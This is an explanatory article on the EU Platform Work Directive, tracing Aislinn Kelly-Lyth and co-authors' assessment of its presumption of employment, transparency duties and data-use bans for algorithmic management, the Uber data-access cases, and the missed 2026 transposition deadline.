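# Aislinn Kelly-Lyth on the EU Platform Work Directive and its rules for algorithmic management

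## What did the Commission propose in 2021, and how did Kelly-Lyth and Adams-Prassl judge it?

The Platform Work Directive, officially Directive (EU) 2024/2831, is a European Union law on the working conditions of people who find paid work through apps and websites, and the first EU law written to regulate management by software. The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed it in December 2021. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, in which the national governments vote, adopted a changed version in October 2024. Aislinn Kelly-Lyth, then a researcher at the University of Oxford and now a barrister in London, and Jeremias Adams-Prassl, a professor of law at Oxford, commented on the proposal the day it came out and again five days later. They welcomed it but had reservations, and in May 2022 they and a colleague published a list of amendments based on them.

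### Platform work and the gaps in existing law

A digital labour platform is a service that organises paid work electronically at a customer's request. Ride-hailing and food delivery are familiar examples, but people also do cleaning, care work, translation and data entry through platforms. In its *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), the European Commission estimated that over 28 million people in the EU worked through platforms and expected the number to reach 43 million by 2025.

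Algorithmic management is the use of software to do an employer's work of hiring, assigning, monitoring, paying, disciplining or dismissing people. For example, when a courier delivers restaurant meals through an app, software chooses which orders to offer, tracks the courier's location, and adds up delivery times and customer ratings. Based on those figures, it may withhold a bonus or suspend the account. The courier often does not know which data count or the reasons for a decision, and may have nobody at the company to ask.

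The Commission estimated that nine out of ten platforms active in the EU classed the people working through them as self-employed, which generally left them with no right to a minimum wage, paid leave or limits on working time. It accepted that most of these people really were self-employed, but thought that up to five and a half million might be misclassified employees. Courts and authorities in the member states had already issued more than 100 judgments and 15 administrative decisions on the question, mostly in the workers' favour. Software made misclassification harder to see, because a courier who never hears from a supervisor looks independent even when ratings and sanctions leave them little choice.

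Employee status would not have given workers a right to know how the software worked either. A 2019 EU directive requires employers to tell staff the basic terms of their work, but this does not cover algorithms. An EU regulation from the same year gives self-employed "business users" of online platforms some protection when a platform ranks them or suspends their accounts, but it has no rules on human monitoring of automated systems and does not apply to employees.

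That left the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's general law on personal data, which covers people whatever their employment status. Article 22 gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Adams-Prassl (2026), in *Regulating AI at Work*, lists contract, authorisation by law and explicit consent as exceptions. Where an exception applies, the organisation must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the outcome.

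Article 88 of the GDPR allows lawmakers to adopt more specific rules on personal data in the employment context, including the way work is organised, but it gives workers no new right. The idea behind it predates the GDPR. Spiros Simitis, a pioneer of data protection law, argued in the 1990s that a single set of data rules for every sector would be inadequate for employment.

Platform workers' experience supported Simitis's argument. Those who went to court found it hard to show that a particular automated decision had affected them "significantly". The GDPR also gives its rights to individuals, without giving unions or labour inspectors the kind of role they have in labour law. In a Dutch case, Uber argued that its drivers had abused their right to see their own data, because a union had coordinated their requests to find out how the company's algorithms worked.

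When the Commission consulted employers' organisations in 2021, they agreed that there were problems, but on algorithmic management they wanted the EU to concentrate on implementing and enforcing the laws it already had or was about to pass. The Dutch case weakens their position, at least in part, because better enforcement of an individual right does not turn it into a collective one.

### Kelly-Lyth and her co-authors

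Kelly-Lyth studied law at Cambridge and Harvard. From 2020 to 2022, according to Blackstone Chambers' profile *Aislinn Kelly-Lyth*, she researched algorithmic management at Oxford and was a representative for the Cleaners and Allied Independent Workers Union. Her Oxford post was at the Bonavero Institute of Human Rights, on the iManage project, which Adams-Prassl leads and the European Research Council funds. She became a barrister in 2022 and practises at Blackstone Chambers in London. From October 2023 to January 2024 she was seconded to the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator.

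Kelly-Lyth's writing on the proposal is joint work. She and Adams-Prassl published *Improving Working Conditions in the Gig Economy* (2021) on the Oxford Human Rights Hub on 9 December, and *The EU's Proposed Platform Work Directive* (2021) on Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law blog, on 14 December. With Halefom Abraha, a postdoctoral researcher at the same institute, they published *Finetuning the EU's Platform Work Directive* (2022) on the Oxford Business Law Blog on 17 May. In January 2023, the three of them and M. Six Silberman, another member of the project, argued in *WIRED* for a broader directive that would also cover algorithmic management outside the platforms.

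The academic articles followed in a 2023 special issue of the *European Labour Law Journal*. "Regulating algorithmic management", by Adams-Prassl, Abraha, Kelly-Lyth, Silberman and Sangh Rakshita, sets out a full scheme of rules for software that manages people. Kelly-Lyth and Anna Thomas wrote "Algorithmic management: Assessing the impacts of AI at work", on how employers should study the effects of such systems. Kelly-Lyth alone wrote "Algorithmic discrimination at work", but it is about equality law, which she thinks is already robust and needs reinforcement more than reform. Her view of the Commission's proposal therefore cannot be separated from that of her co-authors.

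Kelly-Lyth's recorded judgements concern the draft Directive, and she does not appear to have published any comment on the adopted version. Two of her former colleagues, Silberman and Adams-Prassl, have. They co-wrote *Implementing Article 20 of the EU Platform Work Directive* (Ebenhöh, Hampel and colleagues, 2025), a post on the channels through which platform workers may talk to one another, and both contributed to a 2026 legal commentary on the algorithmic management chapter.

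### The proposal of December 2021

The Verfassungsblog post gives the draft's date as 8 December 2021, but the official document, COM(2021) 762, is dated 9 December, and the Council received it that day. The draft has four substantive chapters between the opening definitions and the final provisions.

The chapter on employment status would have required member states to have procedures for deciding whether someone is an employee, based on how the work is done rather than the label in the contract. It relied mainly on a presumption of employment, which treats a person as an employee unless the platform proves otherwise.

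The chapter on algorithmic management would require platforms to tell workers about the systems that monitor them and make decisions about them. People would have to monitor the systems' effects, and explain and review significant decisions on request. The chapter would also bar platforms from using some kinds of data and require them to consult workers' representatives before introducing new systems or substantially changing existing ones.

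The Commission used the term "transparency" for a separate set of rules that had little to do with algorithms. Platforms that are employers would have to declare the work to the authorities of the country where it is done. All platforms would have to disclose how many people regularly work through them, with what status and on what terms. National authorities often lacked this information, especially when a platform operated from another country.

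The enforcement chapter gave workers a right to redress and allowed their representatives to bring claims on behalf of several people. In disputes about employment status, courts could order a platform to hand over evidence, including confidential information about its algorithms. If a worker could point to facts suggesting they had been dismissed for using these rights, the platform would have to prove that it had another reason.

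The Commission expected its measures against misclassification to cost platforms up to €4.5 billion a year. It put the cost of the new rights on algorithmic management, together with the transparency and enforcement measures, at "negligible to low". On those figures, a platform had far more to gain from fighting the presumption of employment than from fighting the rules on algorithmic management.

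### The first verdict

Kelly-Lyth and Adams-Prassl subtitled their Verfassungsblog post "A Promising Step." They rightly called their conclusion tentative, since Parliament and the Council could still rewrite the draft.

Kelly-Lyth and Adams-Prassl approved of the proposal's rules made specifically for work. For years, the legal fight over the gig economy had centred on whether drivers and couriers were employees. The proposal took a position on that question, but it also regulated how platforms could use software to manage workers, and most of those provisions applied whether or not the workers were employees. Kelly-Lyth and Adams-Prassl saw this as the EU acting on Simitis's old argument and using the room that Article 88 of the GDPR had left for such rules. The new articles built on Article 22 of the GDPR, whose protection they described as more limited and individualised.

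Kelly-Lyth and Adams-Prassl also thought the draft would make rights easier to enforce. Workers can do little with their rights if they don't know their own status or can't get evidence, and the two authors believed the draft addressed both problems. Workers' representatives would receive information directly, instead of having to assemble it through repeated data requests as the Dutch union had tried to do. Representatives could also go to court, and public bodies would be expected to act against platforms that broke the rules even if nobody had complained. But the authors warned that the effect of the presumption was hard to predict, because each member state has its own court procedures.

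They also liked that the proposal set a floor. Article 20 of the draft allowed member states to give workers more protection than the Directive required, and barred them from using it to justify giving less. Kelly-Lyth and Adams-Prassl wrote that this contrasted "starkly" with the draft AI Act, a general law on AI systems in all sectors, which the Commission had published in April 2021. The draft Act classed systems for recruiting and managing workers as high-risk and set requirements for them, so it would have affected employment while "shutting the door to regulatory innovation at the domestic level". The worry is that if the EU harmonises the standard for a product, a country may no longer be able to set stricter rules for its use at work.

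The Commission itself lent the contrast some support. It acknowledged that the AI Act proposal did not take into account differences between national rules on working conditions and contained no safeguards for the working conditions of people affected by such systems. The objection was to the 2021 draft, however, not to the AI Act that the EU adopted in 2024.

The proposal also gave member states less freedom to set stricter rules than the post suggests. The Commission explained that, for self-employed people, such rules had to be compatible with the EU's internal market. This limit matters a good deal because most platforms treat their workforce as self-employed, but Kelly-Lyth and Adams-Prassl did not mention it.

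Their main criticism was that the proposal covered only platforms, although warehouses and offices were using the same kind of software. By May 2022 they also wanted narrower changes. *Finetuning the EU's Platform Work Directive*, which they wrote with Abraha, proposed four amendments to the algorithmic management chapter but still called the proposal "a well-drafted instrument". Michael Veale, Silberman and Reuben Binns reached much the same view in 2023 and warned that the provisions would meet fierce lobbying. Their view is not quite independent, because Silberman and Binns have both written with Kelly-Lyth.

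### From proposal to law

The proposal took almost three years to become law. Parliament settled its negotiating position on 2 February 2023 and the Council followed on 12 June, according to European Sources Online's *Proposal for a Directive on improving working conditions in platform work*. Their negotiators reached a deal on 13 December 2023, but it failed on 22 December. They reached a second deal on 8 February 2024, which the Council approved on 11 March.

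The March vote was a surprise. Catherine Jacqueson and Alberto Barrio, of the University of Copenhagen, wrote in a 2024 post on the blog EU Law Analysis that several governments had been holding the text back until Greece and Estonia stopped abstaining and voted in favour. Germany still abstained, and France, the main opponent, seemed to have softened. Parliament voted for the text on 24 April, and the Council formally adopted it in October. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024) is dated 23 October 2024 and appeared in the Official Journal on 11 November. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law.

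The negotiations mainly changed the presumption of employment, where more money was at stake. Jacqueson and Barrio call it "much watered down" in the final text. They say the algorithmic management chapter stayed close to the Commission's draft until January 2024, when the negotiators made a few changes.

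## Who do the rules protect?

The Directive protects people who work through digital labour platforms. Most of its rules on algorithmic management cover the self-employed as well as employees, but only employees also have the protection of labour law, so the presumption of employment matters a great deal. The Directive does not cover staff in ordinary warehouses and offices.

### The two-criteria test

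In most legal disputes, the person who makes a claim has to prove it. A courier who believes she is an employee must therefore show that the platform directs and controls her work, although the platform holds most of the evidence. The Commission wanted to shift that burden to platforms, reasoning in its proposal that they have a complete overview of the facts, particularly of the algorithms they use to manage people.

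Article 4 of the proposal did this in two steps. First, someone had to show that the platform controlled the work in at least two of five ways. Aloisi and Georgiou (2022), in *Two steps forward, one step back*, list the criteria. The platform:

- sets the pay, or an upper limit on it;
- imposes binding rules on appearance, conduct or performance;
- supervises the work or checks its quality, including electronically;
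- restricts the freedom to organise the work, for example to choose hours, refuse tasks or send a substitute;
- restricts the possibility of building a client base or working for others.

If two of these applied, the law would have treated the worker as an employee. The platform could then have rebutted the presumption by proving that the relationship did not meet the national definition of employment. The presumption would have stayed in force while the platform challenged it.

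The proposal's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, narrowed the criteria somewhat. Rules required by law or needed for customers' health and safety did not count as control, and neither did customer ratings on their own.

Kelly-Lyth and Adams-Prassl illustrate the test in their Verfassungsblog post with a pay limit and a dress code. Suppose a platform caps what a courier can earn per delivery and makes her wear its jacket. The cap meets the first criterion and the jacket meets the second, so a court would have to presume she is an employee. She would not need to prove that the app tracks her or punishes her for refusing orders. The platform might answer that she works for two competitors, sends a friend when she is busy and bears her own business risk. If it dropped the jacket rule, she would need another criterion, probably electronic supervision, and an insulated bag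 required for food hygiene would not count.

Kelly-Lyth and Adams-Prassl called the presumption a welcome step but had doubts about how it would work under different national procedures. The same two facts might lead to a quick decision in one country and years of litigation in another.

### Too demanding or too broad?

Gali Racabi, a labour law scholar at Cornell, was less satisfied. Writing about the proposal on the blog OnLabor, Racabi admired its breadth but thought the test of employment status might disappoint American readers, because both of its steps were "murky" and platforms could exploit whatever the member states and their courts left unclear.

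Aloisi and Georgiou wanted one criterion to be enough. They argued that courts in Italy, Spain, France and the UK already used a looser idea of control, so requiring two could leave workers worse off than under national case law. They overstate the danger a little, because a worker who failed the test would have lost only the presumption and could still have proved her case without it. But Eva Kocher, a labour law scholar, warned in Verfassungsblog's *A Timid Proposal* (2023) that the list reduced central evidence of employment, such as supervision, to one indicator among several. Courts might then deny employee status to people who would clearly have had it before.

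The second step also troubled the critics. When national courts decide who is an employee, they look at more than control, and may ask who bears the business risk or how far the worker is integrated into the company. Aloisi and Georgiou thought this would make the presumption easier to rebut than it first appeared. Kocher argued that if the worker must first qualify for the presumption and the platform can rebut it without limits, the burden of proof in effect stays on the worker. She preferred the European Parliament's version, which had no criteria. The proposal covered only platforms that organise work, and she thought that was reason enough to presume they were employers.

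Platform operators, who contested the proposal heavily, objected that it did the opposite and threatened genuine self-employment. They had a point about the criteria, since a website that caps the rates of independent translators and checks their translations would have met two of the five. The Commission answered that such a website could rebut the presumption, and its recitals listed the freedom to choose hours, refuse tasks and use substitutes as typical of genuine self-employment. This is sound in law, but rebuttal costs money, and a small platform might prefer to stop working with freelancers. Still, the Commission expected the Directive to reclassify between 1.7 and 4.1 million people, a small part of the 28 million it thought were working through platforms.

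### Article 5 of the Directive

The Council and Parliament pulled the test in opposite directions, and the final text followed neither. Wolters Kluwer's *Implementing the Presumption of Employment of the Platform Work Directive* compares the versions. Applied to the courier with the capped pay and the jacket, they give different results:

| Version | What triggers the presumption | Result for the courier |
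|---|---|---|
| Commission's proposal | Two of five criteria | Presumed an employee |
| Council's position | Three of seven criteria | Not presumed an employee unless she proves another criterion |
| Parliament's position | Platform work itself | Presumed an employee |
| Adopted Directive | Facts indicating direction and control under national law | Depends on the country |

Article 5 of the adopted EU text requires courts to presume employment where they find "facts indicating direction and control", but it doesn't list criteria for this. Courts interpret the phrase according to national law, collective agreements and practice, taking into account the case law of the EU's Court of Justice. Once employment is presumed, the platform has to prove that the person is not an employee. Each member state designs its own presumption, but it must be effective, make proceedings easier for workers and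 not add to what they have to prove.

This has some advantages over the proposal. Platforms cannot design their contracts around a single European checklist, and no EU threshold can weaken more generous national case law. The directive's recitals also recognise that a platform may exert control through penalties and pressure as well as direct orders, which fits how platforms manage people through apps. A member state that wants to go further can adopt Parliament's unconditional presumption, which, in Wolters Kluwer's analysis, is the only sure way to comply.

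The drawback is that there may be 27 different presumptions of employment. Some countries, including Belgium, Spain and Portugal, already had one based on control, while most had none that covered platform workers. Greece had a presumption of self-employment, which the same analysis considers incompatible with the Directive.

The presumption could also become circular. A legal presumption normally lets someone prove an easy fact in place of a difficult one, but direction and control are what courts already look for when they decide whether someone is an employee. If a country demands strong evidence of them before the presumption applies, a worker will have to almost prove her case before the presumption helps her. The requirement that the presumption be effective should rule this out, but the Directive does not define how much evidence is too much.

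The courier's prospects therefore depend on where she works. A country could copy the Commission's list, and then the pay cap and the jacket would be enough. Elsewhere a judge might consider them too little and ask whether the app also cuts off couriers who refuse orders. But if it does, that fact might count for more than under the proposal, where it met only one criterion.

Even if she succeeds, the presumption may not reach as far as the Commission intended. The Commission's proposal would have let tax authorities and social protection bodies rely on it, but Article 5 excludes tax, criminal and social security proceedings unless a member state chooses to include them. Such proceedings can involve a lot of money. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, report that Spanish authorities are seeking about €450 million in contributions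 and fines from the delivery company Glovo. The presumption also isn't retroactive, so for a contract that began before 2 December 2026, it applies only to the period from that date.

The courier's representatives can start proceedings for her where national law allows, and an authority that thinks a platform may have misclassified her must act on its own initiative. This matters because many workers fear that a platform will drop them if they sue.

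Some platforms use couriers who work for subcontractors. Article 3 requires member states to give people who work through such intermediaries the same level of protection, where appropriate by making the platform and the intermediary jointly liable. Bronowicka and Kocher (2026), in *Employees without Employers*, support a stricter rule that would ban subcontracted labour in German food delivery. The Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the German states, has suggested requiring platforms to employ their workers directly.

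### Rights for the self-employed

If the platform rebuts the presumption, the courier loses her claim to the minimum wage but keeps most of her rights over the software. This is possible because the Directive has two legal bases in the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Article 153 lets the EU set minimum standards for the working conditions of employees. Article 16 lets it protect anyone's personal data. Software that assigns orders or suspends accounts has to process data about particular people, so the EU could regulate it under Article 16 without first deciding who is an employee.

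The Commission included the self-employed because it considered that automated systems affect people in similar ways, whatever their contracts call them. During the negotiations, the governments tried to separate more sharply the rules on working conditions, which protect employees, from the rules on personal data, which protect both groups (Council of the European Union, 2022). The Directive keeps that division, so its health and safety rules do not cover the self-employed.

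Aloisi and Georgiou saw a contradiction in this arrangement, because if control is what makes someone an employee, it is unclear how a person under intense algorithmic management can still be self-employed. They feared that platforms would exploit the ambiguity. Their worry is reasonable, but removing the rights would not have solved the problem. Status disputes can last for years, and a suspended courier needs an explanation now. The explanation may also help her prove that she is an employee, because under Article 4 of the Directive courts must consider the use of automated systems when they determine her status.

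The Council's change to the definition of a digital labour platform is harder to defend. It added a condition, kept in the final text, that the service must use automated monitoring or decision-making systems. A company that organises gig work without them falls outside the Directive, so its workers cannot use the new presumption either. Kocher objected that such systems often obscure the hierarchy on a platform but are not what makes it a platform. Racabi had reported fears that the proposal would miss sites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people complete small digital tasks, but the final Directive expressly covers online work and its recitals discuss this kind of microwork.

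### Warehouses and offices

Kelly-Lyth and Adams-Prassl objected mainly that the definition of a digital labour platform left out most ordinary employers. Amazon was already using automated decision-making in its warehouses, and more employers had begun monitoring office staff at home during the pandemic. The Commission acknowledged that algorithmic management had spread beyond platforms.

The Commission justified covering only platform workers by saying that they have few practical opportunities to organise. Kelly-Lyth and Adams-Prassl replied that hybrid work was dispersing other workforces too, and that unions in traditional workplaces would find the same information and consultation rights just as valuable. They knew that Nicolas Schmit, the commissioner responsible, had a mandate only for the platform economy, but they hoped the proposal would be broadened during the negotiations. Spain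 had shown that broader rules were possible by applying its own rules on algorithmic management to all employers.

It made sense to limit the Directive's presumption of employment to sectors where status is in dispute, because it has little use in a warehouse where everyone already has an employment contract. Applying the same limit to the algorithmic management chapter looks strange, because an employee who loses a shift over a software-generated score needs an explanation as much as a courier does. The final recitals make the limit look even stranger, since they cite automated management as a reason why platforms are a distinct way of organising work.

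The negotiators kept the limit, and the Oxford project has continued to argue against it. In his policy brief of June 2026, Adams-Prassl writes that the Directive leaves "traditional workers" unprotected from the same harms. He also does not think the EU's AI Act fills the gap, because it is product safety legislation and gives individuals no meaningful rights. The brief draws on the whole team's work and lists Kelly-Lyth among its researchers, but only Adams-Prassl signed it.

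The brief offers eight policy options that would apply to employers of every kind. They would ban automated dismissal and certain kinds of monitoring, and restrict the legal grounds on which employers may use management software. Employers would have to inform staff and workers' representatives about these systems, consult the representatives on decisions about them, and assess the systems' effects every year. Workers would also gain a right to decisions based on accurate facts. Several of these ideas are already in the Directive in some form, and the brief uses it as an example of what EU law can do.

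Not all of this would need a new law. For consultation, Adams-Prassl suggests adding a point on algorithmic management to the EU's 2002 directive on informing and consulting employees. He does not oppose the software as such, and cites a system that the telecommunications company BT built to assign repair jobs, with input from the workers it would manage. The system saved money and still gave the workers some say over their schedules.

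The European Commission has moved some way towards this position, at least in its statements. Its undated web page *Future of Work in Europe* states that algorithmic management and AI at work must be transparent and subject to human oversight. The page refers to guidance on algorithmic management, but the consultation it describes with unions and employers is about telework and the right to disconnect. Member states can themselves extend the rules, but Germany was not planning to in September 2026, according to Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026).

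### The missed deadline

Only four member states had even the platform rules in place by the deadline of 2 December 2026, Stawiska (2026) reported for the news site EUobserver in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*. Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*, cites EUobserver's count and names the four as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had implemented parts of the Directive, and Malta and Cyprus already had laws that gave platform workers employment status. About ten other countries had finished consultations or published work plans.

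The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli had counted only three countries, not including Lithuania. They found that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft law, and that France's labour minister had said the country would be late.

The Commission does not appear to have confirmed the figure of four. It issued a statement on the day of the deadline, but The Brussels Times' report on it, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026), gives no count. The report quotes Roxana Mînzatu, the Commission's executive vice-president for social rights, urging governments to transpose the Directive "swiftly, fully and effectively". She had told Parliament in *Answer for question E-001243/25* (Mînzatu, 2025) that the Commission would check after the deadline whether the national laws were complete and correct. The four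 countries acted on time, but their laws may still be incomplete or incorrect.

Governments that delay can face fines. In 2025 the Court of Justice ordered Germany to pay €34 million for transposing a directive on whistleblowers late. According to Stawiska, unions also worry that some countries will use the new laws to weaken existing protections.

The delay directly harms workers because a directive binds governments, not private companies. A courier in Germany cannot rely on Article 5 alone against a platform until Germany passes a law implementing the Directive. Until then, she can only ask the courts to interpret existing German law in line with the Directive as far as possible.

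## What must platforms disclose, and what may they never do with workers' data?

Platforms must tell the people who work through them, and their representatives, what the software monitors and decides, and which factors affect its decisions. They may not read people's private messages, or use data to detect their moods or predict who will join a union. The Directive is stricter than the proposal on most of these points, but it lacks the protection that Kelly-Lyth and her co-authors wanted for the self-employed against software that puts them under "undue pressure".

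### Article 6 of the proposal

Article 6 applied to software that monitors work and software that makes or supports decisions with a significant effect on working conditions, such as pay, access to orders or account suspension. A platform had to disclose that a monitoring system existed and what it tracked, including customer ratings. For a decision-making system, it also had to disclose the types of decision, the main parameters and their relative importance, and how a worker's data or behaviour influenced the result. It had to state its grounds for suspending accounts or refusing pay.

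Suppose an app offers orders to couriers based on their distance from the restaurant, their ratings and how often they accept orders. Article 6 would have required the platform to name these factors and tell couriers which mattered most, such as their acceptance rate. It did not require the platform to show them the code or the calculation behind any one offer.

Workers would have received this information in a document by their first working day, and again on request or when the system changed substantially. Their representatives and the labour authorities could also request it. Article 9 of the proposal required platforms to consult workers' representatives about new or substantially changed systems. The representatives could bring in an expert, and the platform would pay if it had more than 500 workers in the country.

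### Uber and the union's data requests

Kelly-Lyth and Adams-Prassl valued the representatives' right because unions had been relying on the data rights of individual members. A union that wanted to know how an app assigned rides had to find willing drivers, help them send requests and piece the answers together. On Verfassungsblog, Kelly-Lyth and Adams-Prassl said they expected the proposal to end "specious conflicts" such as the Dutch case in which Uber called this coordination an abuse of rights.

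They did not mention that the Amsterdam District Court had already rejected Uber's argument on 11 March 2021, nine months before they wrote. According to WageIndicator's *March 2021* summary, the court held that the drivers did not need a special reason to see their data, and that wanting to check whether Uber handled it correctly and lawfully was enough. James Farrar directs Worker Info Exchange, the organisation through which the drivers' union wanted to pool its members' data. According to Computer Weekly's *Uber and Ola ordered to hand over more data to drivers*, he said the court had "completely rejected" the case against organising data collectively.

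The drivers won much less on the data itself. The court found that their request for all the data Uber held was too general. It also refused most of their specific requests, including those about driver profiles and the pricing system, because they were imprecise or threatened passengers' privacy. Uber had to hand over only the data behind the ratings, in anonymised form.

The drivers did better on appeal. On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal granted most of their requests in three related cases against Uber and Ola, another ride-hailing company. Metikoš (2023) explains in a commentary on the rulings, *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, that the companies had to disclose the factors behind their automated decisions and the weight of each at an aggregated level. The information had to be complete enough for a driver to understand the reasons for a decision. The companies pleaded trade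 secrets, but the court held that this could not justify withholding everything. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023* summary, the court gave Uber a month to comply or face a penalty, and held that a PDF did not count as machine-readable data.

In the case about dismissed drivers, a court found in October 2023 that Uber had still not complied with the ruling the drivers had won and ordered the company to pay €584,000, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

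The litigation supports Kelly-Lyth and Adams-Prassl, though more because of the delay than Uber's abuse argument. More than two years passed between the first ruling and the appeal, and a union with a right to the information would not have needed to start with individual requests. But Article 6 could not have replaced those requests entirely, because it would have given the union general information about how Uber's system worked, and the drivers also wanted to check their own records.

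### Explanations under the GDPR

Metikoš sees a weakness in the appeal ruling. The drivers relied on Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, which gives people "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, but the court applied it only to decisions that software takes alone. If a manager signs off a suspension that the software recommended, the driver may get no explanation, even if the software in effect made the choice. Metikoš prefers the approach of the Austrian data protection authority, which granted a request for this kind of information in 2020 although the process was not fully automated.

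The EU's Court of Justice has since reduced the problem. In its *SCHUFA* judgment, as Adams-Prassl notes, it treated a decision as automated where a human drew strongly on a software-generated output. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complex formula would not be enough, but saying how far different data would have changed the result might help. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must submit it to the authority or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

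Kelly-Lyth still directs lawyers to the GDPR. The slides for her September 2025 lecture, *Algorithmic discrimination* (Kelly-Lyth, 2025), list Article 15(1)(h) and the "suitable safeguards" that Article 22 requires for automated decisions under the heading "Achieving transparency". The lecture was about discrimination claims, in which a worker must find out how a system treated her before she can show that it treated her worse than others. The GDPR also applies outside platform work and binds companies directly, so a warehouse worker can rely on it, as can a courier in a country that has not yet transposed the Directive.

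However, the right of access may become weaker. The Commission has proposed limiting it through Article 12(5) of the GDPR, which deals with unfounded and excessive requests. The privacy organisation noyb (2026) recommended rejecting the change. Depending on its final wording, the limit could revive the argument that Uber lost in Amsterdam.

### From Article 6 to Article 9

The negotiators kept the Commission's list of disclosures and added to it. These are the main differences between the proposal and Article 9 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024):

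| Subject | Proposal | Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring systems | Their existence and what they track | Also the aim and method of monitoring, and who receives the data |
| Decision-making systems | Types of decision, main parameters and their weight, grounds for suspension or refusal of pay | Also the categories of data they use |
| Other automated systems that affect people in any manner | Nothing | Types of decision |
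| Job applicants | Nothing | Concise information before recruitment starts |
| Workers' representatives | Information on request | Detailed information before use, before relevant changes and on request |

The last row matters most for the Dutch problem because a union no longer has to know that a system exists before asking about it.

Article 9 also lets a courier take the data her work generates, including her ratings, to another service, or have the platform send it directly to a third party. The recitals give another platform as an example of a third party, but nothing in the article rules out a union or a data pool like the one the Uber drivers planned. The Oxford project's proposal would also give representatives a continuous, machine-readable feed of workers' data if the workers consent.

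Representatives of self-employed couriers have weaker rights. They can obtain the information only where national law provides for such representatives, and only to protect the data of the people they act for. The Directive gives them no right to be consulted.

### The limits of information

In September 2023, Adams-Prassl and colleagues warned that companies could overwhelm workers by disclosing too much technical material. A forty-page description of a dispatch system hardly helps a courier, but a union can hire someone who understands it and compare the experiences of hundreds of couriers.

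This idea comes from the Oxford group's most complete statement of its position, the 2023 article "Regulating algorithmic management: A blueprint". Adams-Prassl and colleagues identify two gaps in existing law: algorithmic management worsens privacy harms and the imbalance of information between employers and workers, and it weakens human control over decisions. To address the first, they propose redlines, limits on the purposes of data processing, and information rights for individuals and their representatives. Their other proposals concern human involvement.

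The 2026 policy brief proposes that employers notify people when they apply, when they receive an offer and at least once a year after that. The notice could list every input and its weighting, the outputs, the role of any humans and the name of the software vendor. Representatives could ask for more detail, which employers would have to provide within a month. Adams-Prassl also wants the notice to be concise, which is hard to reconcile with such a list. The Directive handles this better because individuals receive a short version about the systems that directly affect them, while their representatives receive the full version, which individuals can also request.

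But even a clear notice does not stop a harmful practice. If the courier learns that she will lose the best shifts by refusing two orders in a row, she can only adapt to the rule. Her representatives can object, since Article 13 of the Directive requires platforms to consult them about new systems and substantial changes. It also lowers the threshold at which the platform pays for their expert, from 500 workers to 250. The platform can still go ahead after consulting them.

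Adams and Wenckebach (2023), in *Collective regulation of algorithmic management*, therefore argue for co-determination, which gives workers a share in the decision itself. Where it applies, an employer cannot listen to workers' objections and then introduce the system anyway. They base their case on the power that algorithmic management gives employers, and offer their proposals partly as improvements to the Blueprint, published in the same journal issue. Aloisi (2024), in *Regulating algorithmic management at work in the European Union*, similarly wants worker representatives to help design companies' digital personnel policies. He reasons that collective bodies are well placed to deal with workers' data because data about one worker also reveal things about others.

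The Oxford group accepts part of this. Adams-Prassl calls information and consultation "a minimum requirement", and wants countries that already have co-determination to extend it explicitly to management software. The two sides disagree mainly about countries without co-determination. Adams and Wenckebach are right that consultation leaves the final decision with the employer, but the EU would struggle to introduce co-determination everywhere. The EU treaties require governments to agree unanimously on co-determination laws, and they barely reached a majority for the Directive.

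### Redlines

A redline is a practice that the law bans regardless of safeguards, so workers do not have to bargain over it. Article 6(5) of the proposal contained four. Platforms could not process data on a worker's emotional or psychological state, her private conversations or, with some exceptions, her health. They also could not collect data while she was neither working nor offering to work.

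Article 7 of the Directive bans platforms from using software to infer a person's ethnic origin, migration status, political opinions, disability, health or trade union membership, among other things. Platforms may not identify someone by searching a database of faces or fingerprints, although they may check a courier's selfie against her own earlier photo. The bans apply from the start of recruitment and cover any automated system that takes or supports even minor decisions about people.

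The negotiators also removed the proposal's general ban on processing personal data that were not "strictly necessary" for the worker's contract. The four bans had been examples of that rule, and only they remain in the final article. According to the recitals, platforms should not rely on a worker's consent, because she is rarely free to refuse, but a platform may still try to justify its processing by its own "legitimate interests" under the GDPR. The 2026 brief would bar all employers from using that justification.

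### Predicting who will join a union

In their May 2022 post on the University of Oxford law blog, Abraha, Adams-Prassl and Kelly-Lyth proposed three additions to the redlines in Article 6(5), including a ban on fully automated dismissal. Recommendation 3 would have banned "predicting the exercise of legal rights provided in Union or national law". They thought this practice was as dangerous as those already on the list, and gave the example of an employer predicting whether a branch of its workforce will unionise.

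The danger is that an employer can dismiss a worker before she joins a union, when a law against dismissing union members does little to protect her. Adams-Prassl and colleagues add that software can use data about current staff to flag future workers as likely activists, and that such products are already on the market. A right to information would hardly help, because a rejected applicant may never suspect that software made a prediction about her.

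Article 7(1)(d) of the Directive grants most of the request. It bans platforms from processing personal data to predict whether people will exercise their rights under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, including freedom of association, collective bargaining and action, and information and consultation. A separate ban on inferring union membership strengthens this protection. Article 7 also protects applicants because it covers recruitment.

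But not all legal rights are fundamental rights. The Charter includes paid annual leave, parental leave, protection against unjustified dismissal and access to a court, so a platform that predicts which couriers will sue probably breaks the rule. Rights that exist only in ordinary legislation are less clearly covered. For example, a 2019 EU directive lets employees ask for a more predictable form of employment, but a platform that predicts who will ask could argue that the right to ask is not fundamental. The wording in Recommendation 3 would have settled this question.

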